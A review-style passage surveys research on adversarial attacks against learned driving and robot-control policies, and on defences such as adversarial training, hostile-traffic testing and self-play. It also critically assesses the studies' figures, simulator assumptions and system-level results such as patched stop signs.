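Most of the evidence on attacks against learned driving policies comes from experiments in which researchers train a policy in a simulator, disturb its input and count the failures. They developed these methods on video games and simulated robots before applying them to cars, and the older experiments still include some of the most thorough tests of defences.

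### Video games and walking robots

The first attacks, around 2017, targeted programs that play Atari games. Researchers added noise to the screen image, so faint that a person would hardly notice it, and the programs chose bad moves. Such a program has to find the ball or the opponent in the image before it can choose a move, and the noise mainly disrupts that first step.

A policy can be vulnerable even if it doesn't take images as input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a small grid world and a policy without a neural network. The attacker can only change the agent's reported position to a neighbouring square, but this is enough to make a policy that normally reaches its goal walk into a trap repeatedly. Using a policy that also uses earlier observations almost eliminates the effect,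 because it can compare each reported position with the previous ones.

Their main experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which policies make simple robots walk and run. Like the driving policies, these policies receive a list of numbers, from 11 for a one-legged "hopper" to 111 for a four-legged "ant". The attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's reward, and it needs no access to the inside of the victim's network. When the attacker could change each of the ant's input numbers by up to 0.15, an undefended ant's average score fell from 5,687 to −872, meaning the ant walked backwards. The strongest earlier attack had lowered the score to 268.

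For the defence, the researchers let attacker and victim learn in turns. They also tried giving the victim a memory, and adding the 2020 penalty for letting a disturbed observation change the action. The ant's worst scores show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Defence of the ant | Score without attack | Worst score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 |
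| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Training against the attacker | 4,894 | 33 |
| Training against the attacker, with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 |

On its own, training against a strong attacker therefore did little to help the ant. But training with memory beat the penalty alone on the hopper and a two-legged "walker".

The testing was unusually strict. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method and attacked every policy in six ways, using hundreds of separate attackers per policy. For each method, they reported the policy with median robustness under its most damaging attack.

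Even so, later attacks lowered the scores of existing defences, so testing only against older attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient attacker, which first picks the most harmful action and then calculates a disturbance that leads the victim to choose it. In tests reported in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a walker trained with the 2020 penalty scored 4,875 without an attack, 3,356 under the 2021 attack and 997 under this two-step attack. Newer defences were not always better. On the hopper, the worst score was 1,286 for the 2020 penalty, but 993 and 1,171 for two later methods, RADIAL and WocaR. The 2025 paper's own method reached 1,990.

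Researchers still disagree about whether a penalty can replace an attacker in training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, generally prefer penalties because they require fewer simulated runs. They correct the constant in the 2020 bound. They also show that RADIAL and WocaR minimise parts of a similar bound, and that this explains why adding the 2020 penalty to either method helps. But *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that penalties alone did not improve performance against strong attacks.

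### A few well-chosen moments

The driving studies use the traffic simulator SUMO and, with small variations, the 26-number observation and single acceleration command described earlier. *Sharpening the Spear* attacks policies trained with three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3. The policies must turn left across traffic at an intersection without lights or merge from a slip road, and without an attack they crash in at most 2% of drives. In the main test, the attacker may disturb up to 4 steps in a drive of at most 30, changing each number in the observation by at most 0.05. The attack causes collisions in 56% to 83% of drives and disturbs about three steps on average.

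An attacker with so few attempts rarely causes a crash early in its training, so it gets little feedback. The study therefore collects successful attacks by earlier attackers, trains an "expert" to imitate them, and keeps the new attacker's behaviour close to the expert's until the new attacker's own results improve. This guidance raised the TD3 policy's collision rate from 39% to 81% on the left turn but lowered it from 66% to 56% on the merge. Because the attacker without guidance caused more collisions on the merge, these rates cannot be taken as worst cases.

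The attackers also trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times as long as their victims. That is easy in a simulator, but a real-world attacker would need a good copy of the victim and its surroundings to train on.

*Less is More* had already reported collision rates above 90% with about three attacks per drive in most of its left-turn tests. It attributes this to the rarity of dangerous moments. A car is at high risk only during the few seconds when it crosses the intersection, while a wrong acceleration on an empty approach road mostly causes discomfort or delay. Lin and colleagues had used the same idea before the driving studies, attacking Atari programs only at moments when the choice of move mattered most.

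The study also reports an improvement of at least 130% in "attack efficiency" over an attacker without a limit. This measure favours attackers that attack rarely. In the version that *Sharpening the Spear* uses, it equals the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of attacks. Suppose one attacker causes a crash in 90% of drives with 3 attacks, and another in every drive with 20 attacks. The first scores 0.77 and the second 0.37, even though the first causes fewer crashes. An attacker without a limit can also wait for the right moment, so a limit can't make the best possible attack stronger. The experiments do show that a few attacks are enough to cause crashes in this simulator.

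The parameter lists in the driving papers omit the length of a step, so the duration of an attack can only be estimated. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan and colleagues) reports that undefended cars cross the intersection at around steps 15 to 20. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car moving at 13 m/s would cover only 6.5 m in those five steps. Most intersections are wider than that, so the steps are probably much longer. SUMO's default is one second. If the studies kept it, four attacked steps amount to four seconds of false information.

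Each false decision would also greatly change the car's speed. From 7.5 m/s, one second of full braking at 7.6 m/s² stops the car, and one second of full acceleration takes it to the simulator's limit of 15 m/s. Three attacks in these studies may therefore correspond to thirty consecutive attacks on a car that decides ten times a second.

### Training the attacker and the driver together

Both recent defences train the driving policy against an attacker that keeps learning. Fan and colleagues call theirs IGCARL, and Wei and colleagues call theirs CARRL. One step of training works as follows:

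1. The simulator produces the true observation, for example an oncoming car 40 m away.
2. The attacker reads it and chooses an acceleration that would be dangerous, such as pulling out at full power. In CARRL, it also sees how many attacks it has left and what the policy was about to do, and it may decide to wait.
3. A gradient method searches for small changes to the observation that bring the policy's output as close as possible to the dangerous acceleration.
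4. The policy acts on the altered observation, and the simulator moves all the cars according to their true positions.
5. The attacker receives 1 point for a crash and nothing otherwise. The policy receives its usual reward.
6. The software stores the result, and the learner uses it to improve. In CARRL, the driver and the attacker take turns, so that each one faces a fixed opponent while it learns.

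This procedure can produce a policy that copes with attacks but drives badly without them. Fan and colleagues add two limits to prevent this. The first requires the policy, when its observations are undisturbed, to choose actions that are unlikely to lead to a crash, according to an estimate the attacker learned during its own training. The second keeps the acceleration chosen under attack close to the one the policy would have chosen without the attack. Each limit has a penalty whose weight grows while the policy violates the limit and shrinks while it complies.

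Fan and colleagues let their attacker act at every step. CARRL allows at most 5 attacks in 30 steps, which Wei and colleagues consider more realistic, but this gives the policy few attacked steps to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore store attacked and ordinary steps separately and take half of each training batch from the attacked ones. They also limit how much an attack may change the policy's choice of acceleration, but only on attacked steps.

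### What the defences achieved

Both studies test the left turn in SUMO and largely share their comparison methods. Two of these methods, SAC with a safety constraint and FNI, train without an attacker. FNI learns to estimate how dangerous a situation is. A third method, published by He, Huang and Lv in 2024, trains against an attacker. According to Fan and colleagues, this attacker searches for the disturbance most likely to cause a collision, but looks only one step ahead. The table gives the percentage of drives in which the car completed the turn without a collision when the attack could change each number by at most 0.05.

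| Policy | Fan and colleagues: no attack | Attack at every step | Wei and colleagues: no attack | At most 5 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 12.7 |
| SAC | 100 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 12.8 |
| SAC with safety constraint | 100 | 4.8 | 96.3 | 48.2 |
| FNI | 100 | 7.0 | 100 | 23.3 |
| He, Huang and Lv | 98.5 | 68.2 | 81.7 | 42.2 |
| The study's own defence | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 95.6 |

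Each new defence clearly improves on the alternatives in its own test, but the headline figures are not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues report a relative improvement of "at least 27.9%", which corresponds to 19 percentage points. Wei and colleagues' reduction in collisions of "at least 22.66%" is in percentage points, from 61.3% to 38.7% at a budget of 0.07.

A defence can also fail abruptly as the budget rises. With CARRL, the car crashed in 3.7% of drives at a budget of 0.03 and in 4.4% at 0.05, but in 38.7% at 0.07. A safety case based on the first two results would not have accounted for this jump. Against small changes of up to 0.01, adversarial training brought no benefit in Fan and colleagues' test, where plain SAC completed 99.2% of turns and IGCARL completed 96.0%.

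IGCARL also completed 87.2% of turns against an attacker with a budget of 0.05, but only 74.5% against one with a budget of 0.03. This cannot happen with one fixed policy and the best possible attacker, because the larger budget allows every disturbance that the smaller one does. Either the attacker with the larger budget missed attacks it could have used, or the researchers trained a separate policy for each budget. If they trained separate policies, the one trained for 0.05 might also be the better choice at 0.03.

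The ranking of two defences reverses between the two studies. At a budget of 0.03, He, Huang and Lv's method beats SAC with a safety constraint by 57% to 17% in Fan and colleagues' tests, but loses by 48% to 68% in those of Wei and colleagues. The studies use the same simulator and task, and several researchers worked on both, but they differ in how often the attacker may act, and their policies were trained separately. Results for He, Huang and Lv's method also vary by 15 to 23 points between training runs in these tests. If a ranking can reverse within one simulator, an engineer has little reason to assume that it will hold in a vehicle. Wei and colleagues also did not include IGCARL in their comparison, so their study does not establish which of the two newest defences is better.

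Success and collision rates don't always add up to 100%. Under attack at a budget of 0.03, Fan and colleagues' TD3 policy completed 3% of its turns and crashed in 45%. In the other 52%, it did neither, and its average speed fell to 8.2 m/s. A car that fails to finish a turn is safer than one that crashes, but it may still block an intersection.

Even the perfect scores without an attack are weak evidence by the standards of road safety. Wei and colleagues tested 500 drives for each of five training runs. Zero crashes in 2,500 drives is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of about 0.12%, or one crash in every 830 left turns.

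Fan and colleagues mention a second 2024 paper by He, Huang and Lv, *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, among methods that check whether an action is safe before the car carries it out, but object that such methods usually assume accurate observations. Their own comparison and the one by Wei and colleagues include only safety measures that the policy learns in training. Neither tests a robust policy with a separate checker, so the results don't show how many of the remaining crashes a checker could prevent, or whether it would make the robust training unnecessary.

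### Slower driving and familiar attackers

Training for robustness often lowers normal performance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 2020 penalty roughly halved the normal score of a running robot called HalfCheetah, from 7,117 to 3,632. The worst attack then lowered that reduced score by only 17%. Combining the penalty with memory and a learning attacker raised the normal score to 6,157 and the worst score to 4,806, so part of the drop in normal performance was avoidable. The strength of the attacker in training also matters. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes a setting that made policies so pessimistic that they learned more slowly, while leaving the attacker out made them too optimistic.

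In the driving studies, the main drawback of the defences is lower speed. Without an attack, CARRL averages 10.98 m/s, 15% less than PPO, although both complete every turn. Wei and colleagues regard the lower speed as justified caution. IGCARL's speed is closer to PPO's, at 12.57 m/s against 13.05 m/s.

CARRL's lower speed may explain some of its advantage, because a slower car has more time to recover from a false observation, but the results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. At a budget of 0.05, SAC with a safety constraint averaged 11.7 m/s under attack and crashed in half of its drives, while CARRL averaged 10.9 m/s and crashed in 4.4%. A better test would add an ordinary policy with a speed limit of 11 m/s.

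Policies also adapt to the attacker they train with. In the robot experiments, the ant trained against a weak attack scored −672 under a strong one, hardly better than with no defence. Wei and colleagues trained a version of their policy against an attacker that could act at every step. It drove worse than CARRL both without an attack and under well-timed attacks, which they attribute to a lack of undisturbed driving in its training. Under constant attack, CARRL crashed less often than this version but completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its drives must have ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn.

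The driving studies cover a narrower range of attacks than the robot experiments. Fan and colleagues also tested IGCARL against random noise and a simple one-step attack, but measured only how much the acceleration changed. Their results show that this is a poor substitute for counting crashes. Under the one-step attack, TD3's acceleration changed the least of all the comparison methods, yet TD3 failed in most drives against the learning attacker. By planning several disturbances in a row, the learning attacker exploited a weakness that the one-step attack did not reveal.

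### Producing the same disturbance on a road

The disturbance in these studies changes each number only slightly, but it would be very hard to produce from outside the software. At each attacked step, the gradient method can shift all 26 numbers at once, each in the direction that most helps the attack. To make the car turn left too early, the attack may have to make the oncoming car appear slightly farther away, the one behind it slightly closer and the attacked car's own speed slightly lower. An attacker outside the software would have to distort the readings of several sensors in different directions at the same moment. The car's own speed typically comes from sensors on its wheels, which stickers and projected light cannot affect.

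The attacker must also know the exact numbers that the policy is about to receive, because the disturbance is calculated from them. Somebody at the roadside would have to reproduce the output of the car's perception module in real time, calculate the disturbance, turn it into a physical signal and deliver it before the policy's next decision. Timing the attack well reduces the number of disturbances needed but requires better predictions of upcoming states. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks which depend on the sequence of states are harder to carry out, because the attacker has to know or predict those states in advance.

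A more realistic experiment in the same simulator could let the attacker change only the four numbers that describe one nearby vehicle, require those numbers to stay physically consistent from step to step, and fix the disturbance before the drive begins. None of the four SUMO studies restricts its attacker in this way. If the collision rate stayed above 50% under these restrictions, the existing results would look much more relevant to real roads.

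The policies are also unusually easy to mislead. Each decision depends only on the current list of numbers, without the memory that helped the robots. The policy sets only the acceleration, so in the left turn it only decides when to go and when to yield. The car cannot steer around a vehicle it notices too late, and an attack cannot push it out of its lane. The studies may therefore overcount collisions, and they miss lane departures entirely.

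Ordinary sensor errors also shift many numbers slightly, but random errors do much less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. Random noise of the same maximum size as the learned attack reduced the undefended ant's score only from 5,687 to 5,261, while the attack made it negative. The high collision rates in the driving studies are therefore evidence of the harm an attacker can do by choosing the errors, but they are weak evidence of how often a noisy sensor would cause a crash.

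*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attacks a driving policy by placing a patterned rectangle at a fixed spot beside the track in CarRacing, a simple driving game. The paper rejects direct changes to the observation as impractical because the attacker needs access to the perception module. The policy controls both steering and speed. The pattern can't change during the attack, so it has to keep misleading the policy for 25 steps while the car's view of it changes. In all three scenes tested, the car ended up near a place the attacker had chosen, whereas random patterns had little effect.

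This attacker's limits are very different from those in the SUMO studies. It may change the pixels inside the rectangle by up to 90% of the full brightness range, but it may not change any outside it. The attack weakens when the rectangle moves partly out of view. The researchers also assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the policy, which receives an overhead image of the track drawn by the simulator. A camera on a real car would capture the rectangle at an angle and under changing light, and a perception module would process the image before any of it reached the policy.

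## Experiments with hostile traffic

Hostile traffic leaves the car's sensors and software untouched. In the running example, if another driver cuts into the 20 m gap and brakes, the policy may respond badly even if perception and the safety layer both work as intended. But physics limits the attacker, since a real vehicle cannot vanish for half a second or change the car's measurement of its own speed.

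### Adversarial policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by *self-play*, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of its opponents. The researchers froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could not alter the victim's input and had no access to the internals of its network.

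In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games, although the change made it worse against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, even though every observation was accurate. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

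Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner up.

These were games in which one side's gain was the other's loss, and a competent runner could have won easily. Driving is largely cooperative, and Gleave and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in such settings. A crash caused by hostile traffic is therefore evidence of a flaw in the driving policy only if a better policy could have avoided it.

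### When a collision is avoidable

Suppose an attacking car cuts in at 15 m/s, the same speed as the car behind, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind starts braking equally hard half a second later. To avoid a collision by braking alone, it needs a gap of 7.5 m, the distance it covers in that half second. The policy driving the car behind has therefore made a mistake if it crashes when the attacker leaves 8 m. With a gap of only 5 m, the same braking leads to a collision at a relative speed of 4 m/s (14 km/h), which the car behind could avoid only by swerving.

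The minimum gap under RSS, the traffic rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is 25.7 m at these speeds. RSS assigns responsibility according to how the situation became dangerous. If the gap shrinks while both cars are in the same lane, the rear car has to restore it. But a car that moves sideways into a gap that is already too short must stop its sideways movement, and is responsible if it doesn't. The other driver should still avoid the accident if they can without causing another. Similarly, having right of way at a green light does not entitle a car to hit somebody who has run a red one.

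The attacker in the example breaks the rules by cutting in at any gap below 25.7 m, but the car behind can still prevent a crash by braking if the gap is at least 7.5 m. At smaller gaps, braking cannot prevent the crash, though RSS can establish that the car behind was not to blame. Blame deters ordinary drivers from cutting in too closely, but may not deter someone who wants a collision.

An attacker can also exploit the caution the rules require. After every cut-in at 15 m, the car has to drop back to 25.7 m, so a few cooperating drivers could keep it well below the speed of traffic without touching it. A study that counts only collisions would not measure this slowdown.

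Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on when the analysis begins. Once a neighbouring car cuts in 5 m ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash, but a cautious driver might have slowed down two seconds earlier, when that car began to drift.

### Testing vehicles with learned attackers

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence from a physical vehicle. The surrounding traffic learns, while the driving system of the vehicle under test stays unchanged. The paper aims to estimate how often that vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic without driving the hundreds of millions of miles that such an estimate normally requires.

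Crashes are so rare that an attacker trained in the usual way gets almost no useful feedback. Feng and colleagues therefore remove every time step when a crash is not possible in the near term and link the remaining steps. In an experiment where a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and tried to cause crashes, this method removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, whereas one trained on all the data did not. In one scene it found, three vehicles surrounded the tested car.

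Counting every crash in hostile traffic equally would greatly exaggerate the crash rate, so the researchers correct for it with *importance sampling*. They weight each crash by P/q, where P is the probability of that sequence of manoeuvres in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the test. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 drives on the road but once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as one thousandth of a crash.

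On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested driving model crashed in about 0.3% of 400-metre drives among hostile vehicles and in about 0.000016% among ordinary ones. After the correction, the two tests gave matching estimates. To reach the same precision, the hostile test needed about 91,000 drives and the ordinary one 190 million.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4 km highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in SUMO, which the researchers synchronised with the car's movements. They estimated the crash rate to within about 30% after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

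Simulated cars reflect no laser light or radar, so these experiments tested the vehicle's planning, control and real motion, but not its ability to detect a physical car cutting in. They also provide little evidence about learned drivers in particular, because the traffic, rather than the vehicle being tested, used reinforcement learning.

The corrected crash rate does not measure resistance to malicious people either, because P comes from recordings of ordinary driving. If almost nobody in those recordings tries to cause a crash, deliberate attacks have a P close to zero and hardly affect the estimate. The uncorrected rate of 0.3% is closer to a measure of performance under attack. However, the researchers trained the hostile traffic to make the estimate efficient, and a more determined attacker would presumably cause more crashes.

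### Training drivers against learned attackers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, use hostile traffic to train the driver. Their method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training, starts from recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each nine seconds long:

1. It keeps the first second of the recording and selects one other vehicle as the attacker.
2. A model trained to predict real traffic proposes 32 paths for that vehicle and gives the probability of each.
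3. The method compares these paths with the policy's last five drives in the same scene. It picks the path with the best combination of being likely in real traffic and leading to a collision.
4. The policy drives through the altered scene in the MetaDrive simulator and learns from the result.

The prediction model is meant to keep the attacker plausible. It gives a low probability to a path that no human driver would take, even if that path would certainly cause a crash. The table compares policies trained on 400 scenes and tested on another 100. CAT generated the hostile traffic for the test, and all figures are percentages.

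| Training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in hostile traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 19.9 | 43.3 | 72.9 |
| Attacker following hand-written rules | 15.6 | 30.3 | 62.4 |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2 | 37.0 | 68.9 |
| CAT | 13.4 | 28.2 | 72.5 |

Training against the hand-written attacker also reduced crashes, but made the policy so cautious that it covered about ten percentage points less of its route. CAT made the policy safer without this loss. The CAT-trained policy still drove poorly, crashing in more than one in eight unaltered scenes. The test setup may have caused some of these crashes, because recorded vehicles follow their original paths even when the car is in the way.

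The attacker's path is also fixed before each drive begins, whereas a hostile human driver could watch the car brake and adjust. CAT uses only one attacker at a time, always a vehicle, and it tests the policy against the same attacker used in training.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) addresses the last problem. Its method, ADV-0, keeps retraining the path generator as the driving policy improves. The study tests each policy against several attackers, including some that were not used in its training. Averaged over recorded traffic and four attackers, policies trained on recordings crashed in 32.0% of drives, those trained with CAT in 27.9% and those trained with ADV-0 in 24.0%. Against CAT's own attacks, ADV-0's policies crashed in 27.1% of drives and CAT's in 31.3%. Robustness therefore carried over only partly to unfamiliar attackers,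 and all of the attackers were simulated.

Wei and colleagues reward their attacker only for safety-critical failures, whereas *ADV-0* rewards its attacker for lowering the driver's total reward. *ADV-0* argues that an attacker trained only to cause collisions misses failures such as stalling at an intersection or leaving the road. This choice has some merit for hostile traffic, since blocking a car is much easier than making it crash. Another successor to CAT, *VILTA* (2026), has a vision-language model write the hostile scenes directly.

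### Removing the impossible scenes

An attacker rewarded for collisions can create scenes in which the driver cannot avoid a crash. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that training on such scenes harms the driving policy, because every action ends in the same penalty and the policy learns only to be overly cautious. They call a scene *solvable* if at least one policy could get through it safely.

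Nobody can check every possible policy, so the researchers counted a scene as solvable if a rule-based expert that knew the other vehicles' future movements could get through it. With the original path generator, 606 scenes counted as unsolvable. After the researchers retrained the generator to prefer scenes that the expert could handle, the number fell to 20. The average shortest time to a collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenes were still dangerous.

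The expert can misclassify both solvable and unsolvable scenes. It may get through a scene only because it knows what is coming, which no real driver does. It also follows its lane and can only brake or accelerate, so a scene that requires a swerve counts as unsolvable.

The 606 unsolvable cases are about 4% of the total, but this probably understates the problem. The published percentages match a count over all 32 candidate paths in each of the 480 scenes. An attacker like CAT's picks the most dangerous of the 32, and that path is more likely than the others to make the scene unsolvable.

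Restricting the attacker to solvable scenes lowered the crash rate from 16.0% to 14.8% in ordinary traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% in hostile traffic. The drop in ordinary traffic is smaller than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes that the current policy was likely to fail lowered the rates further, to 11.8% and 31.4%. These results support Mei and colleagues' whole method better than their claim that unsolvable scenes were holding the policy back.

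All these methods have to compromise between plausible and hostile behaviour. A model of ordinary traffic rules out attackers that drive like no human, but it also makes sabotage unlikely, because saboteurs are rare in the recorded traffic. Policies trained this way encounter careless and aggressive drivers, but may rarely encounter one who brakes to a halt in front of them on purpose.

### Self-play at scale

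In self-play, a policy meets difficult traffic without any designated attacker. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called GigaFlow. Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and the same network controls all of them. Each road user has random reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against traffic. No driver can see the others' weights, so the policy has to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

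The policy outperformed the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. The researchers examined its collisions on two of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scenes | Collisions | Causes, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 invalid starting positions or sensor noise, 4 pedestrians who did not react, 2 other vehicles running red lights |
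| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 55.6% unavoidable behaviour of other vehicles, 41.7% scenes that began with a collision, 2.7% (5 collisions) avoidable and the policy's fault |

This sorting makes the results much more informative than a crash rate alone, although the researchers were judging their own policy. It also shows how many collisions in a benchmark can come from the benchmark itself.

In the best-known result from this work, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, while Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in the policy's test was a copy of the same policy, set to prioritise safety. The result shows that these copies drive safely around each other, but it doesn't measure how the policy handles hostile traffic.

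The runner in Gleave and colleagues' game had also learned by self-play and beaten ordinary opponents, yet an opponent with less than 3% as much training defeated it. GigaFlow's drivers are more varied, which is roughly what Gleave and colleagues recommended as a defence. But none of the reported tests used an attacker trained against the finished policy, so the policy's worst-case performance is unknown.

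Later work suggests that the variety of driving behaviour in training matters more than the distance driven. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them among copies of themselves and among vehicles that follow a standard car-following formula. More training alone did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper credits GigaFlow's random reward weights with addressing this problem.

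Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted GigaFlow's approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on the main CARLA test routes, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. The models were about a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving, so this is not a strict replication.

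In one failure, a policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both stopped without making room. In self-play, the oncoming car is another copy of the policy and can learn to help resolve the standoff, but an attacker could cause the same blockage by refusing to move. In another failure, the policy learned to avoid the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

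Human drivers are another kind of unfamiliar traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave in ways people don't expect and fail to coordinate with them safely. It uses a model of human driving to keep the policy close to human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's pedestrians follow the same equations of motion as its vehicles, and gives each type of road user its own equations.

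### From scenes to vehicles and from policies to people

Hostile scenes transfer to other vehicles more readily than trained robustness does. An engineer can replay a scene with the complete driving stack. If the vehicle has a crash it could have avoided, the engineer has found a real fault, even if the method that produced the scene was artificial. If it doesn't crash, the engineer has wasted one test. Feng and colleagues used traffic trained against one driving model to test a second model without adjustment, and still estimated the crash rate accurately, about a thousand times faster than with ordinary traffic.

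A policy trained against simulated attackers has to cope with people whose methods nobody simulated. The closest evidence comes from the ADV-0 study, which also tested its policies on unusually risky scenes from real recordings. When the traffic reacted to the car, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for policies trained with CAT and 90% for those trained only on recordings. This is a clear improvement, but the people in the recordings were not trying to defeat an automated car. Someone who wants to obstruct a robotaxi may stand in front of it, and CAT cannot simulate this because its attackers are all vehicles.

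None of these studies put its trained policy into a real car and asked people to make the car fail. Feng and colleagues' platform would allow a fairly safe version of this experiment. Volunteers in driving simulators could control the virtual vehicles around a real car on a test track, with a prize for whoever causes the most avoidable collisions or holds the car up longest. Researchers could test the same car with an ordinary policy and with one trained against attackers to see whether the training makes a difference against people.

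## Simulator experiments on complete driving software

An attack that fools one model does not necessarily make the vehicle fail, because the rest of the driving stack may correct the error. Researchers have seldom checked how often this correction happens.

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 53 papers on attacks and defences for the learned components of driving software. It counts these as 63 works because some papers cover several components. Only 16 of the works test how the vehicle behaves, and the other 74.6% evaluate only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, 7.4% of works test the vehicle's behaviour. In drone security, where crashes are also a risk, almost all attack studies test the complete system.

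Over 86% of the papers concern perception, and none concerns prediction or planning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is usually part of the planning module. The papers can therefore help show how a driving stack responds to false information about the road, but they reveal little about how it responds to a misled planner.

A newer count does not update Shen and colleagues' 25.4%, because it measures something else. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidates and kept 21 papers. Not all the candidates were attack studies, and the definition was also narrower, requiring the attacker to manipulate the vehicle's surroundings. In *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) still call the lack of a systematic end-to-end view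 a critical gap.

### A stop sign that the car saw in time

In the best-known test of this gap, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took three published attacks that put a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a camera-based detector misses it. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them beside a real road from 45 m away down to 4 m, and calculated how often each of four detectors recognised the sign in each of nine distance bands.

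They then had a simulated car drive toward a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rates measured on the road. The car ran the rest of the driving software, including a tracker, a planner from Baidu's driving system Apollo, and controllers for speed and steering. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

The most successful pattern made YOLO v2, the detector it targeted, miss the sign 71.2% of the time. Two patterns against YOLO v3 caused misses about 53% of the time, one against YOLO v5 41.0%, and one against Faster R-CNN only 5.2%. But in settings where the car stopped reliably for an untouched sign, none of the patterns caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), in ten runs per setting.

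The tracker explains most of this. In Apollo's settings, it adds an object to its list after 4 consecutive detections and deletes it only after 6 consecutive misses. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. YOLO v3 recognised one of the patterned signs in 90.4% of frames when the car was still 15 to 20 m away. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that the next six frames are all misses is less than one in a million. The sign was therefore on the tracker's list before the car had to brake.

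The component-level figures also look worse than they are. The table shows how often YOLO v2 recognised the sign, with and without the pattern.

| Distance to the sign | Untouched sign | Patterned sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is a plain average of the miss rates in the nine distance bands, and five of those bands lie beyond 20 m, where this detector could not detect an untouched sign either. An untouched sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4% by the same calculation. Between 10 and 20 m, the pattern made the sign slightly easier to detect. The YOLO v5 result is more informative, since the rate is 41.0% with the pattern and would be about 26% without it.

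The system-level result of zero violations comes from ten runs per setting, so it is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% in any one setting. The simulation also deletes detections at random, whereas a real detector that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, because the two images are almost the same. Long gaps in detection, which make a tracker drop an object, are therefore more likely on a road than in this simulation.

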